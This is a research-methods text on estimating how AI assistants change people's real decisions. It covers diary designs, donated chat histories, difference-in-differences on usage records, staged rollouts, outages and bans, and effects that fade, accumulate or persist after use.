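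In an end-of-day reconstruction, people write down each evening what they decided that day. This interrupts them only once a day and lets them explain their choices, although *Conversational, Longitudinal, Ecological Assessment (CLEA)* warns that such entries vary in relevance and clarity. *From Who experiences stress to When It Occurs* notes that people are also more likely to recall events that are recent, unusual or personally important. An evening diary will therefore probably capture a row with a landlord better than a decision to ignore a headache.

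*Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction Studies of AI Systems* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists balancing frequent check-ins, rich data and the burden on participants as one of the main difficulties of long studies. Six signals a day for six months would be about 1,100 per person. A more bearable plan would be to ask for an entry on every major decision throughout, but send random signals in only one week of each month, which would reduce the total to about 250 signals.

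### A model entry

A diary entry should record what the person was inclined to do before they asked anyone. Here is an invented example for someone whose old car has broken down.

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Options considered, including doing nothing | Repair the car, buy a used one, do without | Defines the decision |
| First inclination and confidence | Repair, 60% sure | Estimate |
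| Sources consulted, in order, with their advice and the person's inclination after each | Sister said repair (repair, 70%); chatbot said replace (replace, 65%) | Estimate |
| Choice and confidence | Replace, 80% sure | Estimate |
| Reasons | The repair would cost more than the car is worth | Description |
| What the person thinks they would have done without the chatbot | Probably repaired it | Description |
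| Review after a month | Bought a used car, has the receipt, is happy with it | Checks the action |

Researchers can use the fields marked "estimate" to count how often people moved towards the chatbot's advice. Recording the person's inclination after each source helps to separate the chatbot's influence from the sister's, but not completely, because the sister's advice may have affected what the person asked the chatbot. Researchers also need a comparison group to estimate the decision effect, as they do whenever a first answer is logged before advice.

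The fields marked "description" record how the person understands their own decision, which can be a poor guide to what influenced it. In Anthropic's trial, for example, the analysts often repeated the agent's arguments but rarely mentioned the agent.

The review a month later shows whether the person did what they said they would, but not whether the assistant influenced the decision, since someone can be happy with a car they would have bought anyway.

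### Twenty-five patients in China

*More than Decision Support* (Cao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) is a four-week diary study of real medical decisions by 25 patients in China. The researchers asked them to fill in a form every day about any health advice they had sought from a chatbot or a doctor. Patients also shared the chatbot conversations and gave an interview at the end. Of the 587 entries that described at least one consultation, 478 involved only chatbots, 80 involved both chatbots and doctors, and 29 involved only doctors.

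Patients used chatbots before, during and after their medical appointments. Fourteen of them asked which hospital or department to go to, and 24 asked about diet. Some entries and interviews described decisions in detail:

- A woman with an inflamed ear wrote that she decided to go to hospital as soon as a chatbot told her how serious it could be.
- A woman whose doctor had recommended red-light and ozone therapy limited it to one round, because a chatbot said that more could cause damage. She later discussed this with her doctor, who agreed that it was a viable option.
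- A woman whose doctor wanted to schedule surgery that day said she needed more time to think, and to discuss it with the chatbot and her family.

The form had a question about the chatbot's role but none about what patients had been inclined to do beforehand. The woman with the inflamed ear might have gone to hospital anyway. The therapy case is better evidence of influence, because the doctor's recommendation suggests what the patient would otherwise have done, although patients don't always follow their doctors' advice.

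The study may also have increased how often people used chatbots. Participants earned $1.50 for each entry that described a consultation and nothing for days without one. The researchers also gave them a list of chatbots and example questions. Patients reported a consultation on 84% of possible days. Frequent use isn't surprising, since they all had a health problem, but the payments make it hard to know how often they would have consulted a chatbot otherwise.

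### What people ask for

Chat histories record what people asked and what the assistant answered, and they can go back years. In Europe, people have a legal right to a copy of their ChatGPT data, which they can donate to researchers. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) describes a website built for these donations. Donated files include the messages, when they were sent and which model replied, but they rarely show what the user did next. AI companies can classify far more chats on their own servers, but researchers can ask donors what happened afterwards.

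In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues studied how people ask AI models subjective personal questions. They distinguished asking for a judgment, which they call using the model as an oracle, from asking for help in reaching one.

| What the user is trying to do | Asks for a judgment | Asks for help |
|---|---|---|
| Understand themselves or others | Does this text mean she's upset? | What are some ways to read this text? |
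| Judge what is right or reasonable | Was my manager unfair to me? | What would make the criticism fair or unfair? |
| Choose what to do | Plan my evening for me | What could I do this evening? |
| Express themselves | Write her a love letter | Make my letter shorter |

An AI model sorted the messages into these eight categories, plus one for everything else. On a test sample, it agreed with one human expert on 72% of messages and with another on 74%. Chance agreement would be about 11%, but the model still disagreed with each expert on more than a quarter of the sample.

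The researchers first applied the method to about 68,000 public prompts. Most came from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT models between April 2023 and May 2024. The rest came from *ThoughtTrace* (2026), a newer dataset in which users also noted why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply. In both datasets, users asked for a judgment in over 90% of their personal questions about understanding or judging something. They did so in only about 45% of their personal questions about what to do, and in the others they asked for options or ways to approach the choice.

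The share of requests for a judgment did not change significantly in WildChat over those 13 months. The evidence for a rise comes from 140,834 messages that 52 Americans sent between December 2022 and August 2026. Among each person's subjective personal questions, the odds of asking for a judgment rose by about 40% a year. At that rate, someone who asked for a judgment in half of these messages would do so in 58% of them a year later. People also asked the model to make a decision more often and asked for options less often.

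Requests for a judgment stayed at about the same share of all messages, partly because people asked the model to write fewer personal messages for them. But the donors sent about twice as many messages each year, so the number of requests for judgments rose quickly.

Some of this rise may be due to changes in the models. Cheng and colleagues also analysed a three-week trial that randomly assigned 1,015 people to a chatbot that flattered them, one that challenged them or a balanced one that did neither. The rate of requests for a judgment was 5.4% with the flattering chatbot, 5.5% with the challenging one and 4.4% with the balanced one. The differences are small, but they show that an assistant's behaviour can affect how people ask for advice.

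None of this measures whether the chatbot changed people's decisions. Someone can ask it to choose between two jobs and then ignore its answer. Asking only for a list of options can still affect a decision, because the person may never consider the options the list leaves out.

### What donors didn't know about their own use

Before uploading their histories, the 52 donors ranked the ways they used AI, and most were wrong about which use was most common. Asking the model to make a decision ranked third in their reports but was the most common kind of request in the data. Asking it to lay out different perspectives without giving a verdict ranked second in their reports but second to last in the data.

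Some of these errors may have arisen because donors defined the categories differently from the way the model sorted messages into them. After seeing the results, 92% agreed that the results accurately described their use. This is somewhat reassuring, although people may be inclined to accept a detailed report about themselves.

In written comments, 35 of the 52 donors expressed surprise, including one who wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!" When asked about their AI use in general, 23 said they used it more than they would like, 25 said about the right amount and 4 said less than they would like. The most common change donors planned, mentioned by 19, was to ask for fewer judgments. The researchers did not follow up to see whether they did.

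The researchers avoided suggesting that this kind of use was harmful. But they labelled the two kinds of request "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself", and most people would rather be described by the second. The labels may have added to the donors' discomfort.

### Checking diaries against chat logs

Researchers who have both a user's diary and chat history can match entries to conversations by date and topic. When they find a match, they can check whether the assistant recommended what the user remembers. If a conversation about a decision has no matching diary entry, this suggests that the user forgot it or didn't think it worth recording. The user may also have used another assistant or deleted the chat, which would leave a diary entry with no matching conversation.

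People probably overlook small uses of AI most often. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, 54% of participants used AI to find another word for "enjoy", though almost nobody had predicted they would. This finding is about predictions rather than memories, but a diary that relies on people noticing when they use AI could miss the same kind of use.

Errors in self-reports can also go in opposite directions. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) compared people's reports of their TikTok use with their donated data. People tended to overestimate how long they spent on the app and underestimate how often they used it. Researchers therefore can't correct self-reports by assuming that people always overstate or always understate their use.

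Researchers can compare two incomplete records to estimate how many decisions are missing from both. Suppose a diary contains 20 decisions on which someone consulted an assistant, the chat log contains 30, and 15 appear in both. The diary includes half of the decisions in the log. If it also includes half of those missing from the log, the total is 20 ÷ 0.5 = 40. The two records contain 35 different decisions, so about 5 are missing from both. The true number is probably higher, because important decisions are more likely to appear in both records and trivial ones in neither.

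Researchers can also use logs to help people remember. *To Stop or Not to Stop* (2026), a study of smartphone use, asked people about their intentions several times a day and recorded what they did on their phones. It then interviewed 19 participants, showing each of them reconstructions of what they had been doing on about six occasions when their phone use differed from their intentions. Researchers studying AI advice could do the same with decisions in which someone abandoned their first inclination.

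### Who takes part, and how it affects them

People who agree to share their chats are unlikely to be typical users. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), 767 of 2,884 established ChatGPT users donated their histories, and 425 of those, or 15% of the original group, donated again for a follow-up. A study lasting months would need people to keep donating and could lose many of them each time.

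*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) compared donors with non-donors among users of Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters. Users were more likely to donate their chats if they had used chatbots for longer, disclosed more about themselves or were single, and less likely if they used the chatbots more intensively or had higher well-being. The researchers adjusted for these differences with a statistical model of who donates, which can reduce the bias only if its assumptions about why people donate are roughly right.

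People who find diaries tiring also drop out. Of the 42 patients in Cao and colleagues' study, seven withdrew or lost contact, and the researchers excluded another ten because their entries were too short or irrelevant. The remaining 25 had a mean age of 25, and 21 were women. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a four-week diary study of people who use chatbots for emotional support, had only eight participants. Studies of this size can reveal kinds of influence nobody had thought of, but they can't show how common those are.

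Taking part in a study can also change what people do. Having to state a first answer can have this effect, and seeing a report on their own AI use may make people cut back, so researchers should withhold the report until the study ends. Technical requirements can also affect behavior. *Safety Nudges* (2026) collected chats through a browser extension and asked participants to use only one assistant, either ChatGPT or Claude, for both weeks of the study. This makes the record more complete, but it discourages people from comparing advice from several assistants.

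### Other people in the chats

When someone asks for advice about a marriage or a difficult manager, their chat contains private information about a person who never agreed to join the study. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), which used 202,590 conversations from 1,252 users, automatically replaced identifying details such as names and places with generic labels. But a description of a colleague's illness may still identify that colleague to anyone who knows the donor.

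Donors in *The Rise of AI Companions* could remove sensitive passages on their own computers before submitting anything. Cheng and colleagues collected only category labels and other usage data, not the conversations. However, the text still left the donor's computer, because their tool sent it to Google's Gemini model for labelling.

The more text researchers remove, the less they can learn about influence. A label showing that someone asked for a decision doesn't reveal which option the assistant favoured. As a compromise, the software could also record the user's stated inclination and the assistant's recommendation, using neutral codes such as A and B, and then discard the text.

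### Building a comparison into a diary

Researchers can add a counterfactual to a diary study by randomizing whether participants consult an assistant. After a participant records their first inclination about a decision, the diary app would randomly tell them either to consult an assistant or to decide without one. *Learning by Chatting?* (2026) has already assigned what participants consult, though it studied learning rather than decisions. It gave participants a topic for the day and assigned them either ChatGPT or Google, and they described in a diary how they had used the technology to learn about the topic.

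A diary study could measure whether people depart from their first inclination. Suppose they do so in 15% of decisions without an assistant and 25% with one. Detecting that difference would take about 250 decisions in each group by the formula used for holdouts, so 100 people recording five decisions each would be roughly enough. Unlike in a holdout, moves towards A and moves towards B wouldn't cancel out, because both would count as departures. But effects could still cancel out if the assistant talks some people out of their first plan and reassures others who would have abandoned theirs.

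Some people would ignore the instruction, especially for decisions they cared about, so researchers should compare the groups as assigned. They should also leave out urgent medical and financial decisions. As with randomized leans, to study how influence builds up, researchers would have to keep each person in the same group for months, and they would need far more people willing to keep a diary for that long.

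## Inferring influence from usage records

Companies already hold years of data about people who chose when to use an assistant. A bank may know the day each customer first tried its chatbot and everything they have bought since. Analysing these records costs less than running a trial and can cover a longer period. But nobody assigned these customers to groups at random, so researchers need another way to estimate what the customers would have decided without the assistant.

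### People ask when something is already changing

The main obstacle is that people often consult an assistant because they are about to change something. Someone who asks about mortgages has probably started thinking about moving, and someone who asks how to resign may already have an offer. This is a form of confounding, because the same event can determine both what people decide and when they ask.

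Suppose 1,000 customers ask their bank's chatbot about saving in March, and their average monthly savings rise from £150 in February to £210 in April. If 300 of them had recently had a pay rise and would each have saved £200 more a month anyway, the pay rises explain the entire £60 increase. Comparing these customers with others who never asked would also overstate the chatbot's effect, since fewer of the others had a pay rise to ask about.

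Something similar seems to happen among investors. Hirshleifer found that AI adoption on WallStreetBets, a Reddit forum for amateur traders, tends to rise after surges in retail buying. The finding is about the forum as a whole, not individual members, but it shows how a study could credit AI with purchases that came before its adoption.

Comparing heavy users with light users can't by itself show that use caused the differences between them. In the four-week trial described in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), people who used ChatGPT more reported worse outcomes, but they had chosen how much to use it.

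### Difference-in-differences

*Difference-in-differences* is the usual method for separating an assistant's effect from changes that were happening anyway. It compares the change among people who started using the assistant with the change over the same period among people who hadn't yet started. The invented example below shows the share of money that customers of an investment platform put into index funds, which spread it across a whole market instead of a few companies.

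| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 40% | 52% | +12 points |
| Later adopters, who had not started yet | 41% | 45% | +4 points |
| Difference | −1 point | +7 points | **+8 points** |

The adopters' share rose by 12 points, but some of that rise may have happened without the assistant, perhaps because falling stock prices made everyone more cautious. The later adopters' share rose by 4 points. If the adopters' share would also have risen by 4 points without the assistant, it would have reached 44%. It reached 52%, so the estimated decision effect is 8 points. Comparing only the two groups' final shares would give 7 points instead of 8, because the adopters started one point lower.

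Economists call the assumption behind this calculation *parallel trends*. The two groups can start at different levels, but they must be about to change by the same amount. When they aren't, the error goes straight into the estimate:

estimate = true effect + (adopters' change without the assistant − comparison group's change)

If the adopters would have raised their share by 9 points anyway, the true effect is only 3 points and the other 5 are confounding. Researchers can't check this directly, because they can't observe how much the adopters would have changed without the assistant and have to estimate it.

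Later adopters are usually a better comparison group than people who never adopt the assistant, because people who never adopt may be older, less interested in their investments or already content with a human adviser. But people who start in March rather than September have some reason for starting earlier. If that reason is a new resolution to manage their money properly, the comparison still fails, because the resolution could itself change their decisions.

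### When people start at different times

In real records, some users start in January, others in April and others never. Researchers often used to analyse such staggered adoption with a single regression that had a term for each user, each month and whether the user had adopted yet. The resulting estimate can be badly wrong when the assistant's effect grows over time, because the regression partly uses people who have already adopted as a comparison group for those adopting now.

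Suppose the assistant raises a user's index-fund share by 2 percentage points each month. Everyone starts at 40%, and nothing else changes.

| Group | March | April | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted in January | 46% | 48% | +2 points |
| Adopted in April | 40% | 42% | +2 points |
| Not yet adopted | 40% | 40% | 0 |

Comparing the April group with the January group gives an estimated effect of zero, even though the assistant has raised both groups' shares. If the January group had risen by 3 points that month, the estimate would be −1 point, and the assistant would seem to discourage index funds. Comparing the April group with people who haven't adopted the assistant gives the correct effect, 2 points.

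The remedy is to compare each month's adopters only with people who have not yet started, and then average the results by time since adoption. This gives a separate estimate for each month of use. The later estimates are less reliable because, by the twelfth month, only the earliest adopters have used the assistant for long enough, and few people remain who haven't tried it.

### Checking the months before

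Researchers can test the parallel trends assumption indirectly by comparing the groups before anyone in them adopted the assistant. If the two groups followed similar trends for a year beforehand, it is more plausible that they would have continued to without the assistant.

*Disentangling Answer Engine Optimization from Platform Growth* (2026) shows how an earlier trend can complicate an estimate of influence, though it measured website visits, not decisions. Between January and May 2026, visits from ChatGPT grew 6.1-fold for web pages optimized to appear in AI answers and 3.5-fold for other pages, so visits to the optimized pages grew 1.75 times as much. But the optimized pages were already pulling ahead before January. The ratio of their visits to those of the other pages rose from 0.95 in July 2025 to 2.02 in October and 4.67 in January, so some or all of the 1.75 could be a continuation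 of that trend.

Passing this check supports the assumption but doesn't prove it. A slow drift can be too small to detect before adoption and still bias the estimate later. Suppose adopters' index-fund share was already rising half a percentage point a month faster than everyone else's. Over the three months before adoption, the difference would amount to 1.5 points, which a study with a margin of error of 2 points would miss. Nine months after adoption, the same drift would have added 4.5 points to the estimated effect.

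Sudden changes in a user's circumstances are a bigger problem. A person who inherits money may open an account, consult the assistant and buy index funds in the same week. Their records would show nothing unusual in earlier months, then a jump in purchases when they started using the assistant, and the change might last for years. A graph of such investors' purchases would look the same as one for people the assistant had persuaded to buy.

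### An assistant that recommends index funds

Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, applied this method to real financial decisions. Her data come from Mezzi, a US wealth-management platform that introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024. The data link investors' questions and the AI's answers to what the same people then bought and held. Gupta (2026), in *Your Portfolio on AI*, adds that the data contain 70,000 question-answer pairs and cover several years of trading in all the accounts investors had linked to the platform, including retirement accounts.

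Baldinger considered three possibilities. The assistant might improve people's choices by giving sound advice. It might make companies so easy to research that people traded more individual stocks. Or it might change nothing, because it only affirmed what people already planned to do.

| What Baldinger measured | Change after adoption |
|---|---|
| Investment in index funds relative to individual stocks | +7.6 percentage points |
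| Expected return lost through poor diversification, on average | −43 basis points |
| The same, for less diversified portfolios | −101 basis points |

Gupta puts the increase in the share of new purchases going to index funds at about 23% of the average before adoption, which implies a rise from roughly 33% to 41%. The new purchases also had lower fees and 11–14% less of the kind of risk that diversification removes.

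A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so 43 basis points a year is $430 on a portfolio of $100,000. This is the reduction in return loss, not money that investors were observed to earn. Return loss is the extra return an investor could expect from a well-diversified portfolio with the same overall risk. For example, someone who holds five technology stocks takes on risk that a broad fund would spread out, and can expect no extra return for it.

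The design assumes that, without the assistant, adopters' purchases would have moved in parallel with those of Baldinger's comparison group. Gupta reports that the groups showed no difference in trend before adoption, and that the effect appeared in the month of adoption and was still there nine months later. A gradual drift is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result. A sudden resolution to stop picking stocks could still explain it, since that could lead someone to try the assistant and buy index funds in the same month.

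The 7.6-point estimate is also relative to not using this particular assistant. Baldinger cites surveys in which 54–70% of investors had used AI for investment information or decisions, so many people on the platform may already have been asking ChatGPT elsewhere. If they were getting similar advice, the effect compared with using no AI could be larger.

The 7.6 points is an average, so some users could have moved in the opposite direction. Probably fewer did than usual, because the assistant gave nearly everyone the same kind of advice. According to Gupta, people asked about buying a fund in 3.5% of their questions, but the assistant recommended buying one in 18% of its answers. When the user hadn't mentioned a particular investment, about 90% of the assistant's recommendations to buy were for funds.

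Mezzi provided the data, with identifying details removed. Baldinger discloses that she worked for the company as an unpaid contractor and has no financial interest in it. Gupta chairs her doctoral committee, so this enthusiastic account of the study is not independent.

### When the platform changed the assistant's instructions

Baldinger also tested the assistant's influence without comparing adopters with anyone else. In December 2025, the platform rewrote the assistant's standing instructions to encourage it to recommend specific investments, then reversed the change in January. Gupta reports that the share of answers that explicitly recommended buying rose from 18% to 33% and then fell to 6%. The share of purchases going to funds rose by 8 percentage points while the new instructions were in place and fell by 8 percentage points afterwards.

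This is stronger evidence that the advice itself mattered. A resolution to invest sensibly might explain why people started using the assistant, but not why they bought more funds in December and fewer after the platform changed the instructions back. This result compares two versions of the assistant, whereas the 7.6-point estimate compares using it with not using it, so the two estimates measure different things even though they are similar in size.

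The timing is a weakness because many American investors sell losing stocks for tax reasons, receive bonuses or pay into retirement accounts around the new year. Investors on the platform who didn't use the assistant would have had the same seasonal reasons to trade, so subtracting their change over those weeks would remove most of this problem.

Purchases of funds rose by 8 points in December and fell by 8 in January, which is also a little odd because recommendations rose by only 15 points and then fell by 27. If influence were proportional to the number of recommendations, purchases should have fallen by about 14 points in January. Perhaps some investors had learned to buy funds and kept doing so without a recommendation, or perhaps the December instructions mostly added recommendations that people were less inclined to follow.

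Gupta attributes the assistant's influence to its ability to see people's portfolios and refer to their actual holdings. Investors were more likely to follow answers that mentioned their holdings, while other personal details made no detectable difference. But nobody randomized which answers mentioned holdings. If someone has half their savings in one company, the assistant has an obvious reason to mention it, but that person also has an obvious reason to act without being told. Luettgau and colleagues did randomize access to personal details, and found that it raised self-reported advice-following by only about 4 points.

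### Rollouts, outages and bans

The change of instructions is a *natural experiment*, in which an event outside users' control changes the assistant or their access to it. Several other kinds of event can serve the same purpose.

A staged rollout gives the most useful comparison, because companies often release features to one batch of accounts at a time. As in a holdout, researchers should compare accounts by the access they were given, not by when their owners first asked a question. Suppose the first batch has had an assistant for three months, and the share of money its members put into index funds is 2 percentage points higher than in the second batch, which is still waiting. If 25% of the first batch have used the assistant, dividing the 2 points by 0.25 gives an effect of 8 points on those who used it.

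The calculation needs the same assumptions as the correction for assistant use within a holdout. It also fails if the company starts the rollout with its keenest customers or with regions where business was already improving. A company that plans to study its rollout can avoid this by randomizing the order in which accounts get the assistant, so that the accounts still waiting serve as a holdout.

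An outage makes an assistant unavailable to everyone for a few hours. In a hypothetical example, customers who regularly use an investment assistant put 48% of their money into index funds on ordinary days and 44% during outages, while the share for customers who never use it falls from 42% to 41%. The share falls by 3 points more among regular users, and this difference-in-differences suggests that having the assistant available raises their share by 3 points.

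Many people will put off a decision until the assistant is back, so an outage is most informative about decisions with a deadline. The timing of an outage may also be related to the decisions being studied. If servers fail because a market crash has led millions of people to ask about their savings, decisions made during the outage would be unusual even if the assistant were working. Like a short holdout, an outage can't be used to measure the effect of what regular users have already learned from the assistant.

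Bans last longer, but people get round them. Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in spring 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) estimated what would have happened without the ban by predicting Italy's figures from a statistical combination of other places. Individual productivity recovered fairly quickly after the ban began. One likely reason is that people regained access through virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country. On 3 April, the ban raised the share of Google searches about VPNs by an estimated 52.2 percentage points.

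*Beyond Code* (2025), which used the same ban to study software developers, explains that these workarounds make the estimated effect too small, much as rival assistants do in a holdout. Researchers could correct for this if they knew what share of developers got round the ban, but the figures on VPN searches cover all internet users in Italy. Neither study measured personal decisions, but a study of how the ban affected Italians' spending or investments would have had the same difficulty.

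ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 was also a natural experiment, though a less tidy one. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) used it to test whether people stopped asking strangers on Reddit for information. This matters for defining the counterfactual because people without an assistant might go to a forum for advice.

The number of posts did not clearly change in the first six months after ChatGPT's launch. The estimated effect was about +9% in the 60% of communities that the researchers left out of their exploratory work, and almost exactly zero in the other 40%. Placebo tests, which repeat the analysis with false launch dates, produced estimates centred on zero, and the estimate for the real launch was within their range. Few people were using ChatGPT yet, so the result is weak evidence about what happened once it became popular.

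The researchers also looked at 2024–25, when far more people had access, but declined to attribute the change they found to ChatGPT. By then, search engines were summarizing answers on the results page, which gave people less reason to visit Reddit, but they were also showing Reddit threads more prominently, which sent more visitors there. Researchers can't tell from the number of posts how much each contributed to the change. Waiting longer for an assistant's influence to build up also allows more time for other things to change.

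### New models in public chat logs

Model releases have exact dates, so researchers can check whether users' behaviour changes suddenly when a new version arrives. Qiu, He and colleagues did this in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), using WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They suspected a feedback loop in which AI models learn people's beliefs from data, repeat those beliefs to users, and then learn them again from what users write. Each release trained on newer human data would complete another round of the loop.

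Their mathematical model has one AI and N − 1 users, who are all trying to estimate the same unknown number. The AI gives a weight of λ₁ to each user's belief, and each user gives a weight of λ₂ to the AI's. Users treat the AI as an independent source, although its view already includes theirs, so they count their own evidence twice. Whether this leads them astray depends on a simple condition:

- If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, everyone eventually converges on the truth.
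- If it is greater than 1, nobody does, and in the simulations the group became confident in a false value.

With 100 users, the product exceeds 1 whenever both weights are above 0.1. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking and other independent sources of knowledge could move people's beliefs back towards the truth.

An analysis of WildChat found sudden and lasting drops in the diversity of concepts in users' messages after new GPT versions came out. But in some cases diversity increased over time, possibly because people were finding more uses for the models.

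The drops are consistent with the hypothesis, but they could have more mundane causes. A new version may attract different users, or be good at one kind of task that people then ask for repeatedly. Either would change the mix of messages without changing anyone's beliefs. Even if users' beliefs did become more alike, that wouldn't show whether their decisions changed.

Release dates would be more useful if researchers also had records of decisions and knew which option each version favoured. Suppose an old model recommends option A in 80% of its answers and B in the rest, and the new model recommends A in 30%. If the share of users choosing A falls from 60% to 45%, but stays the same among users of other assistants, the flip rate is about 15 ÷ 50 = 0.3, or 30 points. This estimate assumes that the new version affects the choice only through its recommendations. A model that is also better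 at explaining the options could change people's decisions in other ways.

### Why chats need a link to decisions

A larger collection of chats makes it easier to describe what people ask an AI assistant, but it doesn't show what they did next. Researchers writing for HEC Paris describe more than 1.7 million questions about stocks on one of China's largest AI platforms. Blankespoor, Croom and Grant (2024), in *Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Information*, analysed 40,000 questions that investors had asked a chatbot. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* applied automated labels to over 3 million conversations on many subjects.

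A user who writes "thanks, I'll sell it tomorrow" may change their mind, and one who stops replying may have followed the advice, rejected it or left for an unrelated reason. Even when a user reports selling, the message doesn't show whether they would have sold anyway. Comparing the number of questions with overall market activity doesn't solve this, because a fall in a company's share price can prompt people both to ask about the shares and to sell them.

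| Records available | What they can show |
|---|---|
| Chats only | What people asked and what the assistant recommended |
| Decisions only, with a staged rollout | The effect of access to the assistant, but not which advice caused it |
| Chats linked to decisions | How often people acted on particular advice |
| Linked records and a sound comparison group | How many more people chose an option because of the advice |

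Researchers can estimate an assistant's effect on decisions without reading any conversations if they know who had access to the assistant and what everyone decided, but they can't estimate it from conversations alone.

Linking the two also doesn't by itself show what users would have done without the assistant. In Baldinger's data, when an answer recommended a purchase, investors made it within ten trading days 36% of the time. This is only an advice-following rate, though Gupta treats it as a sign of how readily people listen to AI. If an investor has a 3% chance of buying a popular fund on any given day anyway, the chance of buying it at least once in ten days is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26%. An assistant that recommended this fund would appear to have persuaded about a quarter of such investors even if they all ignored it.

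A longer window would count more purchases that investors would have made anyway, while a shorter one would miss investors who take longer to decide. Researchers could subtract the rate at which the same investors bought the fund in the ten days before they asked, but that rate may be too low, because people tend to ask just as they become interested in buying. A better comparison would be with investors who asked similar questions but got no recommendation because the assistant's instructions had changed.

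Investment platforms suit this work because they can record both the conversation and the purchase. If people ask an assistant about jobs or symptoms, its developer has no record of what they then decide. The developer would need payroll or medical data from someone else, and users' permission to link it to their conversations.

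## Effects that build up, fade or outlast use

An assistant's average effect over six months doesn't show whether its influence was growing or disappearing. If a trial finds that users were 6 percentage points more likely than a holdout group to save money in a typical month, the effect might have been 12 points at the start and close to zero by the end, or the reverse. The average also doesn't show what these users will do if they stop using the assistant.

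### Four patterns over time

| Pattern | Example | Design that detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty effect: influence is strong at first and then fades | New users act on budgeting tips for a few weeks, then ignore them | Measure decisions every month in randomized groups |
| Accumulation: influence grows with repeated exposure | The tenth suggestion to save persuades someone who ignored the first nine | Randomize how long people have the assistant |
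| Change in consulting: people ask the assistant more or less often | Someone who used to ask only about loans starts asking about every purchase | Record whom people consult when all groups have the same choice of advisers |
| Carry-over: influence remains when people aren't using the assistant | A user keeps saving after losing access | Add a test period in which all groups face the same conditions |

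These patterns can occur together and hide one another. The number of decisions an assistant changes in a month depends partly on how often people consult it:

decisions changed = decisions made × share on which the user consults the assistant × share of those that its advice changes

Someone who makes 20 decisions a month, consults the assistant on 10% of them and changes 30% of those will change 0.6 decisions a month. If they start consulting it on 20% of decisions, the number doubles to 1.2, although the advice is no more persuasive. But if the novelty also wears off and the advice changes only 15% of those decisions, the number returns to 0.6, and researchers who counted only changed decisions would see no change over time.

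### Measuring repeatedly and varying the length of use

The simplest way to follow an effect over time is to measure the same decision every month in two randomized groups and subtract one group's average from the other's. Detecting a change in an effect can take more people than detecting the effect itself. In the earlier calculation, detecting a 3-point effect required about 4,400 users per group. Detecting a 3-point increase in the effect between the first month and the sixth takes about twice as many if each person's decisions in the two months are uncorrelated, because both monthly estimates contain random error. If the correlation is 0.5, it takes about 4,400 per group.

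Monthly measurements can't show why an effect has grown. The assistant may have become more persuasive with repetition, or it may give better advice about something that matters more in June than in January. Researchers can separate these explanations by randomizing when people start. Suppose three groups get the assistant at the start of January, March and May, and a fourth doesn't get it. By the end of June, the first three groups have had it for six, four and two months. If they differ from the fourth group by 6, 4 and 2 points respectively, its influence has accumulated, and if they differ by 2, 4 and 6 points, it has faded.

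When people decide how much to use an assistant, it is hard to tell whether heavier use changed them. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial in which 981 people were randomly assigned to use ChatGPT by text or voice and to discuss a particular kind of topic. Participants reported their loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use. The revised version of the paper reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. People who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes, but this may be because lonely people chat for longer.

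The amount of use is also hard to treat as a cause, because after the first conversation it is partly an effect of the assistant. Li and colleagues point out that a user's next question may partly reflect the assistant's previous answers, so a person who keeps coming back isn't necessarily expressing a preference they had from the start. Researchers who statistically adjust for the amount of use may therefore remove some of the influence they are trying to measure.

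*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* compared a month of AI use with a single conversation. One group of 2,028 British adults talked to an AI every weekday for four weeks, while another group of 1,506 talked to it once and answered questions a month later. Within each group, the researchers randomized how strongly the AI sought a relationship with the user. After a month of conversations, people given relationship-seeking versions were about 6 points more inclined, on a 100-point scale, to seek AI companionship in future than people given relationship-avoiding versions. After a single conversation, the difference was about 1 point and could have been due to chance. This suggests that repetition matters, but the researchers didn't assign people to the two groups at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

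The first weeks of a study may also be unusual because the chatbot is unfamiliar. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 110 people who already used AI companions talked to a new, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. Their impressions of it at first differed from their impressions of their own companions, but the two began to converge by the third week. The study didn't measure decisions, but its results are a good reason to give participants some time with a new assistant before randomizing its advice, as Velez and colleagues did in their covert persuasion experiment.

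### A test period with the same conditions for everyone

While one group has an assistant and the other doesn't, researchers can't tell how much of the difference in their decisions would remain if the assistant were removed. To find out, they need a test period in which both groups face the same conditions. The invented figures below show the share of users who saved money each month. Two groups each had a different assistant for three months, while another had none. The researchers then switched both assistants off.

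| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 (off) | Month 5 (off) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 40% | 41% | 40% | 41% | 40% |
| Assistant A | 46% | 47% | 46% | 41% | 40% |
| Assistant B | 44% | 47% | 48% | 46% | 44% |

Both assistants raised saving by an average of 6 points while people were using them. In the test period, assistant A's effect disappeared at once, but assistant B's was still 5 points in the fourth month and 4 in the fifth. Perhaps A reminded users to transfer money every payday, while B helped them make a budget. In a three-month trial, the two assistants would have appeared equally influential.

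Part of B's carry-over might come from old decisions that are still in force. A user who set up an automatic transfer in February will keep saving in April without making a new decision. To find out whether the assistant has changed how people decide, researchers should also look at choices that first arise in the test period, such as what users do with an unexpected tax refund.

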